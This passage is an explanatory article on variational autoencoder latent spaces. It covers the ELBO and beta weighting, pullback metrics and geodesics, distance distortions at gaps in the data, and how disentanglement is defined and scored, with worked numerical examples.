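# Why the latent spaces of variational autoencoders are hard to interpret, and how far beta weighting helps

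## How a variational autoencoder works and what it means to read its latent space

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that learns to compress data into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the data from that list. The numbers are called latent variables. One setting of them is a code, written z, and the space of all possible codes is the latent space. For example, a VAE may compress a picture with thousands of pixels into ten numbers. Because the model needs no labels, and ten numbers are easier to examine than thousands of pixels, scientists in several fields treat the latent space as a map of their data. They compare items by how close their codes are, and they name the axes. Whether these uses are justified depends on how the model constructs the latent space.

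Two groups introduced the model independently, about a month apart. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) named it, and *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra, 2014) presented a version with several layers of latent variables. Both groups wanted an efficient way to fit probabilistic models to large data sets, and both mentioned visualising data as one of several uses.

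### One image, from pixels to loss

A black-and-white picture of a heart, 64 pixels on a side, consists of 4,096 numbers. In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) trained VAEs on pictures of this kind. Their network was small, with an encoder of two 1,200-unit layers, ten latent coordinates, and a decoder of three 1,200-unit layers and 4,096 outputs.

The encoder maps the heart to a Gaussian distribution over codes rather than to a single code. It outputs twenty numbers, a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for each of the ten coordinates. The underlying probabilistic model generates a picture by drawing a code z from a prior p(z), usually a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates, and then drawing the picture x from p(x|z). Given a picture, there is a true posterior over the codes that could have produced it, but computing it requires an integral over the whole latent space,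 which is intractable when the decoder is a neural network. The encoder's Gaussian approximates this distribution, so it is called the approximate posterior, q(z|x). In most VAEs that Gaussian is diagonal, meaning that its coordinates are independent of each other. Kingma and Welling present this as a simplifying choice, not a requirement of the method.

Next comes a random draw. For each coordinate the program takes a number εⱼ from a standard Gaussian and sets

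zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼ εⱼ.

In this form, the randomness comes from outside the network, so the derivatives of the loss can pass through μⱼ and σⱼ back into the encoder, and ordinary gradient descent can train the whole network at once. In their experiments, Kingma and Welling needed only one draw per picture with batches of a hundred pictures.

The decoder takes the ten sampled numbers and outputs 4,096 probabilities, one for each pixel being white. The reconstruction part of the objective is the log-probability that these outputs give to the actual picture. A white pixel with a predicted probability of 0.9 contributes log 0.9, or −0.11, and one at 0.5 contributes −0.69. The other part is the KL term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior to the approximate posterior, which measures how far the encoder's Gaussian for this picture departs from the prior. Together they make the evidence lower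 bound, or ELBO, which training maximises:

ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where E averages over codes drawn from q(z|x). It is a lower bound because log p(x), the log-probability of the picture under the model, equals the ELBO plus the divergence between the approximate and the true posterior, and a divergence is never negative. A higher ELBO therefore means a better model of the data, a more accurate encoder, or some of each. Nothing in the formula refers to what any coordinate means.

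For a diagonal Gaussian against a standard Gaussian the KL term has a closed form:

KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²).

Suppose one coordinate for our heart has μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.2. Its share is ½(2.25 + 0.04 − 1 + 3.22), or about 2.25 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). Roughly half of this comes from the mean's distance from zero and half from the narrowness of the distribution. Doubling σ to 0.4 lowers the share to 1.62 nats, but the decoder then receives a noisier number. The share is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. If that holds for every picture, the coordinate carries no information. This is called posterior collapse.

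The two parts of the ELBO are in the same currency, which makes the trade easy to work out. Lifting one white pixel from probability 0.5 to 0.9 gains 0.59 nats, so a coordinate that costs 2.25 nats earns its place once it does this for four pixels. The beta-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced, changes the rate of exchange by a single factor:

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

At β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE. At β = 4 the same coordinate must improve reconstruction by 9.02 nats to offset its penalty, which is equivalent to sixteen such pixels. Higgins and colleagues proposed values above 1, hoping that the stronger penalty would lead the model to encode separate properties of the data in separate coordinates.

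### Posterior means, posterior samples and the aggregate posterior

Each picture has its own approximate posterior, which is often narrow. Averaging these distributions over the whole data set gives the aggregate posterior, q(z), which describes where the data as a whole lie in latent space. The aggregate can look quite different from the individual posteriors. For example, if every picture's posterior has a variance of 0.04 on some coordinate, and the means of those posteriors have a variance of 0.96, the aggregate posterior has a variance of 1 on that coordinate. This matches the variance of the prior, even though each picture's own posterior is much narrower.

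Training passes samples to the decoder, but people who inspect a trained model nearly always plot the posterior mean, μ, and ignore σ. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) compared the samples with the means. They computed the total correlation of each model's codes, which is zero when the coordinates are independent, by fitting a Gaussian first to the samples and then to the means. On one data set of coloured shapes, stronger regularisation generally lowered the total correlation of the samples and raised that of the means. The longer journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), covers more data sets and reports more cautiously that the total correlation of the means does not necessarily fall, and that in a large number of models it is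 higher than that of the samples.

The means of two coordinates can be strongly correlated while their samples are almost uncorrelated, because with a diagonal posterior the sampling noise adds to the variance of each coordinate but not to the covariance between them. For example, if the model barely uses two coordinates, their means might have a variance of 0.01 each and a covariance of 0.009, which gives a correlation of 0.9. Adding a posterior variance of 0.99 to each coordinate lowers the correlation between the samples to 0.009. A plot of the means would therefore show two axes that move almost in step, even though the decoder receives only the almost uncorrelated samples during training.

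How you turn a posterior into a vector hardly matters for some purposes. *Improving VAE-based Representation Learning* (2022) compared different methods, including a random sample and the mean joined to the standard deviation, as inputs to a small classifier, and the results differed by 1.5% or less. But a classifier can learn to ignore a redundant or noisy coordinate, while a person who looks at the axes one by one has no training step to filter it out.

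### Distances, axes and findings that should recur

People often conclude from a latent space that two items are similar because their codes are close together. For example, in *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy*, Alphonse and Scaife (2026) encoded images of radio galaxies into eight coordinates, then reduced the codes to two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbours together. Galaxies that are brightest near the centre and galaxies that are brightest at their outer edges lay in overlapping but ordered regions rather than two clusters. Alphonse and Scaife took this as agreeing with a known physical continuum between the types.

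The distance between two means is a doubtful measure of how different their meanings are, even before considering what the decoder does with them. *Rare Event Detection using Disentangled Representation Learning* (2018) points out that means far apart can represent much the same thing if the posteriors are flat, and means close together can represent different things if the posteriors are sharp. For example, a gap of 0.5 is ten standard deviations when σ = 0.05 but half a standard deviation when σ = 1.

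Distances in the latent space also matter when nobody plots it. *Using latent representations to link disjoint longitudinal data for mixed-effects regression* (2025) uses patients' latent codes at successive time points in a linear regression that allows for differences between patients. Such a model treats a one-unit step along a coordinate as the same amount of change wherever it occurs.

Other conclusions are about what individual coordinates represent, such as size or orientation. Alphonse and Scaife also read their eight coordinates this way. They identified lobe separation, brightness asymmetry, orientation and the number of components, but could not interpret some of the coordinates. Ideally, a code is disentangled, meaning that each generative factor (a property varied to produce the data) has a coordinate to itself.

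Authors seldom write down the further expectation that the finding would recur if someone trained the model again. Strictly, "the model encodes orientation in a single coordinate" is a fact about one training run, in which one random seed fixed the initial weights and the order of the data, rather than a fact about galaxies. Locatello and colleagues used 50 seeds for every setting they tried and found that how well the factors separated depended more on seeds and tuning than on the choice of method.

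Each of these readings can be correct when another is wrong. In a two-coordinate model of shapes, the first coordinate might carry only size, with small sizes taking up nine tenths of its length. The axis reading would then be correct, but distances along that coordinate would misrepresent differences in size. If a model instead has size and horizontal position on separate, evenly spaced axes, rotating the latent plane by 45 degrees preserves every distance but makes each coordinate a mixture of size and position, so neither can be named after a single factor. One training run may also give a clean size axis with faithful distances and the next a mixed one, in which case a sound reading of the first model tells us little about the second. A model may also return the same distortion or mixture on every run, so a reading can recur and still be wrong.

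### Latent traversals and images with known factors

The usual evidence for naming an axis is a latent traversal, a row of decoded outputs made by changing one coordinate and holding the others fixed. Higgins and colleagues encoded a picture, kept nine of the ten coordinates at their inferred values, and moved the remaining one from −3 to 3, a range that covers 99.7% of its prior. In their sprite model with β = 4, one coordinate moved the shape sideways, another moved it up and down, a third changed its scale, and two more both changed its rotation. Alphonse and Scaife swept the same range but held the other coordinates at zero, so their rows show how the output changes around the centre of the prior rather than around the encoding of a particular galaxy.

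Traversals are good at revealing coordinates that barely affect the output. *Disentangled Latent Spaces for Reduced Order Models using Deterministic Autoencoders* (2025), which compresses physical simulations, includes a beta-VAE with ten coordinates, two of which accounted for nearly all the change in the output. Moving the third most active one hardly changed it. A traversal doesn't show whether the same change would appear from another starting code, or whether real data lie along the line, since the decoder will output something for any code it receives. It also tests only the decoder. Testing the encoder requires varying a property of the picture and seeing which coordinates change, as Higgins and colleagues also did, and this is possible only if the properties are known.

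Hence the field's reliance on image sets with known factors, which also make it possible to score a latent space numerically. Five of them recur in the literature:

- dSprites, by Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *dSprites*: 737,280 drawings of a white square, ellipse or heart, varying in shape, scale, orientation and two position coordinates.
- Shapes3D, by Burgess and Kim (2018), in *3D Shapes Dataset*: 480,000 rendered scenes, varying in floor, wall and object colour and in the object's scale, shape and orientation.
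- Cars3D: 17,568 colour renderings of computer-designed cars with three factors, among them the car model and its rotation.
- SmallNORB, by Huang and LeCun (2005), in *THE small NORB DATASET, V1.0*: camera images of 50 toys in five categories, under six lightings and from nine elevations and 18 compass directions.
- MPI3D, from *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019): 1,036,800 images of an object on a robot arm with seven factors, in three versions (simple renderings, realistic renderings and photographs).

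Even in dSprites, the labels do not quite match the images. The orientation label covers a full turn, but a square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn, and the rotation coordinates in Higgins and colleagues' model repeated at those intervals. A more serious limitation is that dSprites and Shapes3D contain every combination of factor values exactly once, which makes the factors independent by construction. In dSprites, for example, large hearts are as common as small ones at every position. The factors behind the radio galaxy images are not guaranteed to be independent, and there is no list of them to check the axes against.

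## How the decoder distorts distances and straight lines

No term in the ELBO requires equal steps in latent space to produce equal changes in the output. A step of 0.1 may leave a digit almost unchanged in one region and turn a 4 into a 9 in another, so distance on a latent plot is not a reliable measure of similarity. The decoder's derivatives at a given code measure how much a small step from that code changes the output.

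### The pullback metric and geodesics

Write f(z) for the decoder's mean output, which for the heart picture is a list of 4,096 pixel probabilities. After a small step δ away from z, a first-order expansion gives

f(z + δ) ≈ f(z) + J(z) δ,

where the decoder Jacobian J holds the derivative of every output number with respect to every latent coordinate. The squared distance between the old output and the new one is therefore

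‖f(z + δ) − f(z)‖² ≈ δᵀ J(z)ᵀ J(z) δ = δᵀ G(z) δ.

The matrix G = JᵀJ is called the pullback metric because it pulls the ordinary distance between outputs back into latent space. For the heart, J has 4,096 rows and ten columns, so G is ten by ten. Each diagonal entry is the squared rate at which the picture changes when one coordinate moves alone. Each off-diagonal entry measures how much two coordinates change the picture in the same way.

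Suppose that in a model with two latent coordinates, the matrix G at some code has diagonal entries 9 and 0.25 and zeros elsewhere. A step of 0.1 along the first coordinate then moves the output by 0.3, and the same step along the second moves it by 0.05. Latent plots often show only the square root of the determinant of G, which measures how much the decoder enlarges a small patch of latent space. *Metrics for Deep Generative Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) calls this the magnification factor. Here it is 1.5, which does not show the sixfold difference between the two directions.

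For a longer journey one adds up small steps. A path γ(t) through latent space, with t running from 0 to 1, has the decoded length

L(γ) = ∫ √( γ′(t)ᵀ G(γ(t)) γ′(t) ) dt.

A geodesic is a path that is locally shortest by this measure. If G is the same everywhere, the geodesics are straight lines. If G varies, a detour through a weakly stretched region can be shorter than the straight line, just as the shortest flight between two cities usually looks curved on a flat map. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, find geodesics by solving a system of differential equations, which requires the derivatives of G. Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017), in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, use a method that needs less computation. They place a chain of codes on the straight line between the two endpoints and shift them until the sum of squared distances between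 successive outputs stops falling. This search can settle on a path that is shorter than its neighbours but not the shortest overall.

The construction assumes a smooth decoder whose Jacobian has full rank. If the rank is lower, some latent steps have length zero because, to first order, they don't change the output. In *Geometry of Deep Generative Models for Disentangled Representations*, Shukla, Uppal and colleagues (2018) checked the rank in a VAE with 16 latent coordinates for MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The Jacobian had rank 8 with ReLU, a common piecewise linear activation function, and rank 16 with ELU, a smoother alternative.

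Chen, Arvanitidis, Shao and their respective colleagues independently developed this approach for neural decoders at about the same time, building on earlier work with another class of models. By September 2026, *Beyond Local Linearity* was describing the pullback metric as a standard tool for studying the latent spaces of generative models.

### Gaps in the data become thin strips

Real data usually have gaps. Few handwritten digits, for instance, are halfway between a 0 and a 1. A standard Gaussian prior has no gaps, and a VAE that fits its data well has an aggregate posterior close to the prior. Chen and colleagues conclude that groups that are far apart in the data end up directly next to each other in latent space, so the decoder has to change its output rapidly at the border. Frenzel, Teleaga and Ushio (2019) write in *Latent Space Cartography* that a small latent volume at such a border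 may correspond to a vast empty volume of data space. A trained VAE matches the prior only approximately, so some of the gap may remain in latent space.

The effect is easy to calculate with one latent coordinate and one output number. Let the data be an equal mixture of two Gaussians centred at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and let the decoder be an increasing function T without noise that turns the standard Gaussian prior into exactly this mixture. The share of the prior below z must then equal the share of the data below T(z). Differentiating that equality gives

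T′(z) = (prior density at z) / (data density at T(z)).

By symmetry, T maps z = 0 to 0, the midpoint between the clusters. The prior density at z = 0 is 0.399, but the data density at the midpoint is only 0.000268, so the slope of T there is about 1,490. At z = 0.67, which maps to the centre of the right-hand cluster, the slope is 0.80.

| Code z | Output T(z) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,490 |
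| 0.03 | 1.01 | 7.1 |
| 0.67 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 2.55 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 3.39 | 0.53 |

The decoder maps a strip of latent space 0.057 wide to the outputs between −1 and 1. The strip covers about 4% of the latent distance between the cluster centres, but its outputs cover half the distance between the centres in data space. Codes at −0.03 and 0.03 therefore belong to different clusters and decode to values 2.02 apart. The code at 1.5 is about 25 times as far from 0.03 in latent space, yet those two codes belong to the same cluster and decode to values 1.54 apart. A nearest-neighbour search in latent space would wrongly match the code at 0.03 with the one at −0.03, from the other cluster, instead of the one at 1.5.

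One might hope that a cleverer decoder, or one with more latent coordinates, could avoid the steep part. It can't. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, prove that any function that turns a standard Gaussian into an equal mixture of two Gaussians a distance D apart, each with standard deviation s, must somewhere have a slope of at least

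s · exp(D² / 8s²).

With D = 4 and s = 0.5 this is 0.5e⁸, or 1,490 again, so the increasing function above is as gentle as possible. The bound holds for any number of latent coordinates. Because the exponent grows with the square of the distance, the bound rises very fast, from about 3.7 for clusters centred at ±1 to 33 million for clusters centred at ±3.

These figures are for a decoder without noise that reproduces the data exactly. Noise softens the step in a real VAE. Because the decoder outputs a distribution, its mean can miss a data point slightly at little cost, and the encoder can afford wider posteriors. Codes from both clusters then fall into the strip, where the best the decoder can do is to output an average of the two. As a rough guide, a jump of height 2 blurred by Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a maximum slope of about 8, which is still ten times the slope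 at a cluster centre. In exchange, the model generates values from the gap that hardly ever occur in the data. (Beta changes this balance through the width of the posteriors, which a later section works out.)

With more than two clusters, the shape of the borders between them in latent space also matters. *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that every code near a border decodes to something unlike the data, so a good generator has borders that are as small as possible. If the number of clusters is at most one more than the number of latent coordinates, and the clusters are equally large and roughly equally far apart, the best arrangement is a set of wedges that meet at the origin. Every wedge in this arrangement touches every other, so we can't infer whether two classes resemble each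 other from the fact that they are neighbours in latent space. The paper's experiments used generative adversarial networks, which also turn Gaussian noise into pictures but have no encoder. One network with three latent coordinates and three classes of digit came close to the ideal arrangement.

Distances are also uneven away from the borders. Because a Gaussian prior is densest near the origin, Frenzel and colleagues expect a latent segment there to cover more varied data than one of the same length near the edge. The table shows a mild version of this, with the slope falling from 0.80 at the cluster centre to 0.53 at z = 3.

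### A rolled sheet, a stretched sheet and a curved surface

People often call latent spaces "curved", but the word can mislead. Shao and colleagues give the example of a straight line drawn on a sheet of paper. Bending the sheet without creasing it makes the line curve in the room, but the line keeps its length and is still the shortest path along the paper.

A decoder can be nonlinear without distorting distances. Rolling the sheet into a tube, for example, is the nonlinear decoder f(u, v) = (cos u, sin u, v). Its Jacobian has the columns (−sin u, cos u, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are perpendicular and have length 1, so G is the identity matrix everywhere. Distances on the latent plane therefore equal distances along the paper.

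The same tube can also be labelled with a coordinate w, where u = eʷ. The first diagonal entry of G then becomes e²ʷ. A step of 0.1 in w moves the output by about 0.1 near w = 0 and by about 0.74 near w = 2, and most straight lines in the new coordinates are no longer geodesics. The paper is still flat, and the distortion comes only from the uneven labelling, so going back from w to u would remove it.

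A surface such as a sphere or a saddle has intrinsic curvature, which does not depend on the choice of coordinates. If the decoder traces out such a surface in data space, G varies from place to place in every coordinate system. For the same reason, no flat map of the Earth shows all distances correctly.

The two-cluster decoder has a single latent coordinate, so its latent space has no intrinsic curvature, but the decoder's slope varies by a factor of more than a thousand. A finding of "almost no curvature" therefore does not by itself justify reading distances off a latent plot. Neither does a finding that straight lines are nearly geodesics. With the constant metric entries 9 and 0.25 from the earlier example, every straight line is a geodesic, but equal latent distances can still represent changes that differ sixfold.

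Curvature matters for whether a better choice of coordinates could make ordinary distances trustworthy. According to *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025), the data can determine Euclidean latent distances only if the decoder is forced to have zero curvature, a constraint discussed again in the section on more reliable readings. In recent work on image generators, *Understanding Latent Diffusability via Fisher Geometry* (2026) also separates these effects, though for encoders rather than decoders. It has separate error terms for local stretching, the bending of the encoder and the curvature of the data.

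### Digits, faces and the decoder's uncertainty

The best-known evidence that geodesic distances are more meaningful than latent ones comes from Arvanitidis and colleagues. Their decoder outputs a mean μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z) for every pixel, so a decoded picture is itself random, and so is its Jacobian. They show that the expected metric is

E[G] = J_μᵀ J_μ + J_σᵀ J_σ,

with one Jacobian for the mean and one for the standard deviation. The second term adds length to any step that changes the decoder's uncertainty. If uncertainty rises steeply where the data end, the term builds a wall around them, and shortest paths stay inside.

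An ordinary network does not produce such a wall, because it learns σ only at codes that occur in training and its values elsewhere are arbitrary. Arvanitidis and colleagues therefore replaced the ordinary network with a radial-basis network, which models the inverse of the variance as a sum of bumps centred on groups of training codes. The inverse variance falls towards zero far from every bump, so the variance grows large there. The width of the bumps depends on a number a, which they chose by hand and which in their words "controls the curvature of the Riemannian metric".

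For the main test they trained a VAE on each of three sets of MNIST digits, with 1,000 pictures per digit, and sorted the codes with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of centres. They ran it once with ordinary latent distance and once with geodesic distance. The F-measure, a score for how well the groups match the true digits, rose each time:

| Digits | Latent distance | Geodesic distance |
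|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 77.6% | 94.3% |
| 3, 4, 7 | 77.8% | 89.5% |
| 5, 6, 9 | 64.9% | 81.1% |

These gains are large, but the experiment doesn't show where they come from, because its metric contains both terms and there is no run with the mean term alone. Part of the geometry was thus a design decision. The decision was defensible, since the radial-basis network also raised the average log-likelihood on held-out pictures of 0 and 1 from −68.25 to −50.34, but an ordinary VAE doesn't include this part of the geometry. Arvanitidis and colleagues remark that many public implementations fix the variance at a constant, in which case J_σ is zero and the wall disappears. The heart decoder outputs a list of pixel probabilities, so it has no separate σ either.

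Chen and colleagues used the mean alone, in two-coordinate models trained with a tighter version of the ELBO. For single pairs of items, they compared the decoded lengths of the straight line and the geodesic. The geodesic was 15% shorter than the straight line for a pair of MNIST digits (62.9 against 74.3), 11% shorter for human walking poses and 64% shorter for a simulated robot arm. The straight line between the two digits crossed four classes, while the geodesic crossed two. For pictures of a swinging pendulum, the straight line was at first shorter than the path through real pendulum positions, and the geodesic followed the data only after they had smoothed G heavily.

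Without a barrier or smoothing, a geodesic, the shortest path as measured after decoding, can cross regions of latent space where the decoder was not trained on any codes.

Shao and colleagues, by contrast, found latent spaces that were nearly flat. They trained VAEs with 32 latent coordinates on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, and on SVHN, which consists of house numbers cropped from street photographs. Their metric used the mean decoder alone. Geodesics were only a little shorter than straight lines, and the pictures along both looked much alike. Points in an ordinary flat space could also nearly reproduce the table of geodesic distances. The method can detect curvature, since on artificial data from a saddle surface the geodesic was about 35% shorter than the straight line.

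One of their comparisons tests which distance better reflects known groups. The score is one minus the share of the total squared distance that falls within groups. Latent distance scored 0.764 on CelebA and 0.902 on SVHN, and geodesic distance scored 0.778 and 0.902. But they used four equal groups of faces and ten equal groups of digits. If the distances were unrelated to the groups, about a quarter of the total would fall within groups for faces and a tenth for digits, giving scores of about 0.75 and 0.90. So on SVHN neither distance grouped the digits to any useful degree, and the similar scores can't count as evidence that latent distance is good enough.

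The uncertainty term must explain some of the disagreement, because Shao and colleagues left it out, so it could not lengthen their straight lines. But results from Shukla and colleagues suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. They also left the term out of the metric, and for plain VAEs on MNIST, geodesic distance still raised the k-means score from 83.3% to 91.7% with 16 latent coordinates and from 87.4% to 96.2% with 80.

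In the same models, latent and geodesic distances were almost proportional overall. Shukla and colleagues measured this with a score that is essentially one minus the correlation between the two distances, and got about 0.07. They took the low value as confirming Shao's claim of near-zero curvature. Nearly proportional distances are compatible with the k-means errors if those errors are concentrated at borders. Most pairs of codes lie well away from any border and largely determine the correlation, while k-means misassigns doubtful items near a border.

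The data matter at least as much. The plain VAE's mismatch score was 0.16 for pictures of chairs from many angles. It was 0.65 for MultiPIE, a set of face photographs with controlled changes of pose and expression, so latent distance was a poor guide to geodesic distance there. CelebA and MultiPIE both show faces, so the subject of the pictures alone doesn't determine the score. The face model also had 512 latent coordinates against 16 for the digits, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the data from that of the number of coordinates.

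The number of coordinates could also help explain why Shao and colleagues found so little. In a 32-dimensional Gaussian, typical codes lie about 5.7 from the origin in nearly perpendicular directions, so a straight line between two of them stays well away from the centre. *Feature-Based Interpolation and Geodesics in the Latent Spaces of Generative Models* (2019) argues that in high-dimensional latent spaces such lines are close to optimal as long as the generator's derivative varies little near them. When the endpoints were chosen so that the line passed close to the origin, the faces in the middle were very poor, and optimised paths avoided them. A model can therefore produce good images along straight lines between random pairs of codes but poor ones along other straight lines.

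Michelis and Becker (2021), in *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, surveyed the whole latent space rather than hand-picked pairs. Their VAE had two latent coordinates, learned four of the MNIST digits, and used the radial-basis variance. From each of 1,000 random codes, they took a straight step in the direction in which the decoder changes fastest, then looked for a shorter route between the two ends. The routes they found were 10.2% shorter on average. These directions were unfavourable, so typical straight lines should be closer to the shortest route, but the search did not guarantee the shortest route, so the true difference may be larger. G also depended strongly on direction, and the direction of fastest change varied across the space, so no single rescaling of the axes would have corrected the distortion.

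Michelis and Becker then encoded 20 pairs of pictures with two VAEs, one with 16 times as many parameters as the other. The savings for the same pair often differed greatly between the models. A smooth-looking interpolation may therefore result from a lucky choice of pair as much as from a well-behaved decoder.

### Models trained to separate a class label

Shukla and colleagues compared plain VAEs with three models that split the code into two parts, one for a chosen property, such as the identity of a digit or a face, and one for everything else. Their main result suggests that disentangled latent spaces are less flat than those of plain VAEs. In the part for the chosen property, the mismatch between latent and geodesic distance was roughly twice that of the VAE on MNIST (0.14 to 0.18 against 0.07) and on chairs (0.26 to 0.32 against 0.16). On MultiPIE, the two models that trained successfully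 had only a slightly higher mismatch than the VAE (0.71 and 0.72 against 0.65).

This is weak evidence about beta-VAEs. All three models learned from labels, or from triplets of pictures in which two were known to share a label, and none relied on a larger KL weight to separate the factors. Such training is designed to separate classes, so sharp transitions between them are expected.

Shukla and colleagues also report larger angles between the tangent planes at pairs of points (32 to 34 degrees against 21 on MNIST) and interpret them as higher curvature. The larger angles mean that the decoded surface bends more, but they don't establish whether better coordinates could flatten it. A rolled sheet of paper, for example, has zero intrinsic curvature even though its tangent planes turn as one moves around the tube.

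### Decoders of image generators

VAEs are now often used in latent diffusion models, image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The VAE compresses pictures into codes, and a second network learns to generate codes by removing noise step by step. Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025), in *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space*, measured how much the decoders of such VAEs stretch the space around the codes of individual pictures. Computing the full magnification factor is not feasible for latent spaces of this size, so they estimated it from the 20 largest singular values of the decoder's Jacobian, which measure the stretch in the directions where it is greatest.

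On CelebA the stretching was almost uniform. It varied much more on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and on ImageNet, a large collection covering a thousand categories. Rao and colleagues had trained the first two decoders themselves as parts of beta-VAEs, and the ImageNet decoder came from Stable Diffusion's public autoencoder. The CelebA result agrees with Shao's, which was obtained eight years earlier with networks several generations older, so the data probably account for much of the near-flatness. CelebA faces are cropped and aligned so that eyes and mouths always appear in about the same place, and there are no obvious gaps between kinds of face. The same may not hold for a more varied collection. Differences in the KL weight, which was 0.01 for CIFAR-10, 0.001 for CelebA and one millionth for ImageNet, may also help explain the results.

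On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the stretching also correlated with the amount of fine detail in the pictures, such as edges and texture (0.72 and 0.64). A code for a photograph of grass can therefore sit in a more strongly stretched region than a code for a plain sky, because a small change to grass alters more pixels. On CelebA, the correlation was negative (−0.29).

The pullback metric is of little use for generators that have no compressed latent space. *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (2025) considers decoders that map codes to data one to one, with as many latent coordinates as data dimensions, as in an ordinary diffusion model that works directly on pixels. Every geodesic then decodes to a straight line in pixel space, because that is the shortest path between two pictures by pixel distance. Along this line, the first picture fades out while the second fades in. A VAE with few latent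 coordinates avoids this cross-fade only because its decoder cannot produce the half-faded pictures in between.

### Pixel distance as a yardstick

That result exposes an assumption made so far, that the sum of squared differences between pixels is a good measure of how different two pictures are. The pullback metric usually uses this sum to measure the change that a latent step causes in the output, so if the sum is a poor measure, the geodesics are unreliable too.

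Pixel distance is a poor measure when it compares two very different pictures directly. If a white heart of 300 pixels moves sideways until it no longer overlaps its old position, 600 pixels differ, whether it has moved 25 pixels or 40. The pullback metric avoids this particular problem because it compares only neighbouring pictures and adds up the steps, so a longer move gives a longer distance. With the smoothed metric of Chen and colleagues, the geodesic distance between two pictures of a pendulum grew in proportion to the difference in the pendulum's angle, as it should.

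Even when geodesics are computed accurately, the pullback metric may not rank different kinds of change by their importance to the user. In a Shapes3D scene, a new wall colour affects a large part of the picture, while a change in the shape of a small object affects only a few pixels near its outline. The metric therefore assigns a much greater distance to the colour change, but someone who cares about shapes would rank the two the other way round.

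The remedy is to measure the output differently. If h is a function that turns a picture into a list of more relevant features, the metric becomes

G_h = J_fᵀ J_hᵀ J_h J_f,

where J_f is the decoder's Jacobian and J_h that of the feature function. Michelis and Becker tried this with a simple digit classifier as h, and the shortest paths then passed through as few digit classes as possible. They also implemented a version with the internal activations of VGG-19, a network for recognising objects. Frenzel and colleagues allow almost any measure of difference, including ones that have no usable derivative. For text, where subtracting one sentence from another makes no sense, they compare the average probabilities that the decoder assigns to words.

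A learned feature function introduces its own errors. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, point out that ordinary image classifiers respond strongly to tiny changes that people cannot see, so a path that is short when measured by the classifiers' features may not look like a small change. They use features from networks trained to resist such changes. In their experiments with the image generators StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3, paths under this metric preserved the class and visual structure where paths under other metrics became ambiguous. These generators are generative adversarial networks rather than VAEs, but the objection to pixel distance applies to both.

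A better metric doesn't by itself keep a path close to the data. Hartwig, Sassen and colleagues (2025), in *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds*, treat measuring distance and staying near the data as separate requirements. They train an additional network to move stray codes back to the region that encoded data occupy, then look for the shortest path within that region under whichever metric suits the application. This keeps paths near the data, as the variance wall does, but doesn't need a decoder that estimates its own variance. *Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration* (2026) also describes the plain pullback metric as taking a lot of computation and being badly calibrated to where the data lie. It lists several substitutes, some of which use the encoder's covariances without differentiating the decoder.

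For data other than pictures, distances also depend on the units of each variable. A VAE for patient records may output age in years, blood pressure and body weight. Recording weight in grams instead of kilograms multiplies its contribution to G by a million, and geodesics will then keep changes in weight small even if that requires very large changes in the other variables. Most people standardise each variable first, which amounts to deciding that one standard deviation of age is as large a difference as one standard deviation of blood pressure.

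## What makes a latent axis meaningful and how this is scored

The axes of a latent space could be meaningless even if every distance in it were faithful. Higgins and colleagues define a disentangled code as one whose single coordinates respond to changes in single generative factors and stay relatively constant when other factors change. Whether a code is disentangled therefore depends on which factors are listed. For example, a code for pictures of a moving square that has one coordinate for horizontal position and one for vertical position is disentangled if those are the listed factors, but entangled if the listed factors are positions along the two diagonals.

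The definition also combines two requirements, and a code can meet one without the other. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* separates them, following Eastwood and Williams's 2018 framework. A code is modular if each coordinate carries at most one factor, and compact if each factor sits in a single coordinate. For example, a code with two coordinates that carry only rotation is modular but not compact, while a code that puts size and colour in one coordinate and leaves another idle is compact but not modular. A code with both properties matches factors to coordinates one to one, which is what people usually mean by "disentangled". Eastwood and Williams use the word for modularity alone, so a published "disentanglement score" may measure either property.

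Informativeness, the third part of their framework, is how well one can predict the factors from the code. A code can have a coordinate that cleanly represents size and still be uninformative about position.

An axis can score well and still be hard for a person to understand. For example, a coordinate might encode only an object's size, but with the six possible sizes in the order 3, 1, 6, 2, 5, 4. It determines the size exactly, so it gets the same score on any measure based on mutual information as a coordinate with the sizes in order. Someone who moved along it would see the object jump between sizes and might never guess the rule.

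### Independent coordinates that mix two factors

It is tempting to treat statistical independence between coordinates as a sign of disentanglement. Suppose that size a and brightness b are independent standard Gaussians, and that a model has the coordinates

z₁ = (a + b)/√2 and z₂ = (a − b)/√2.

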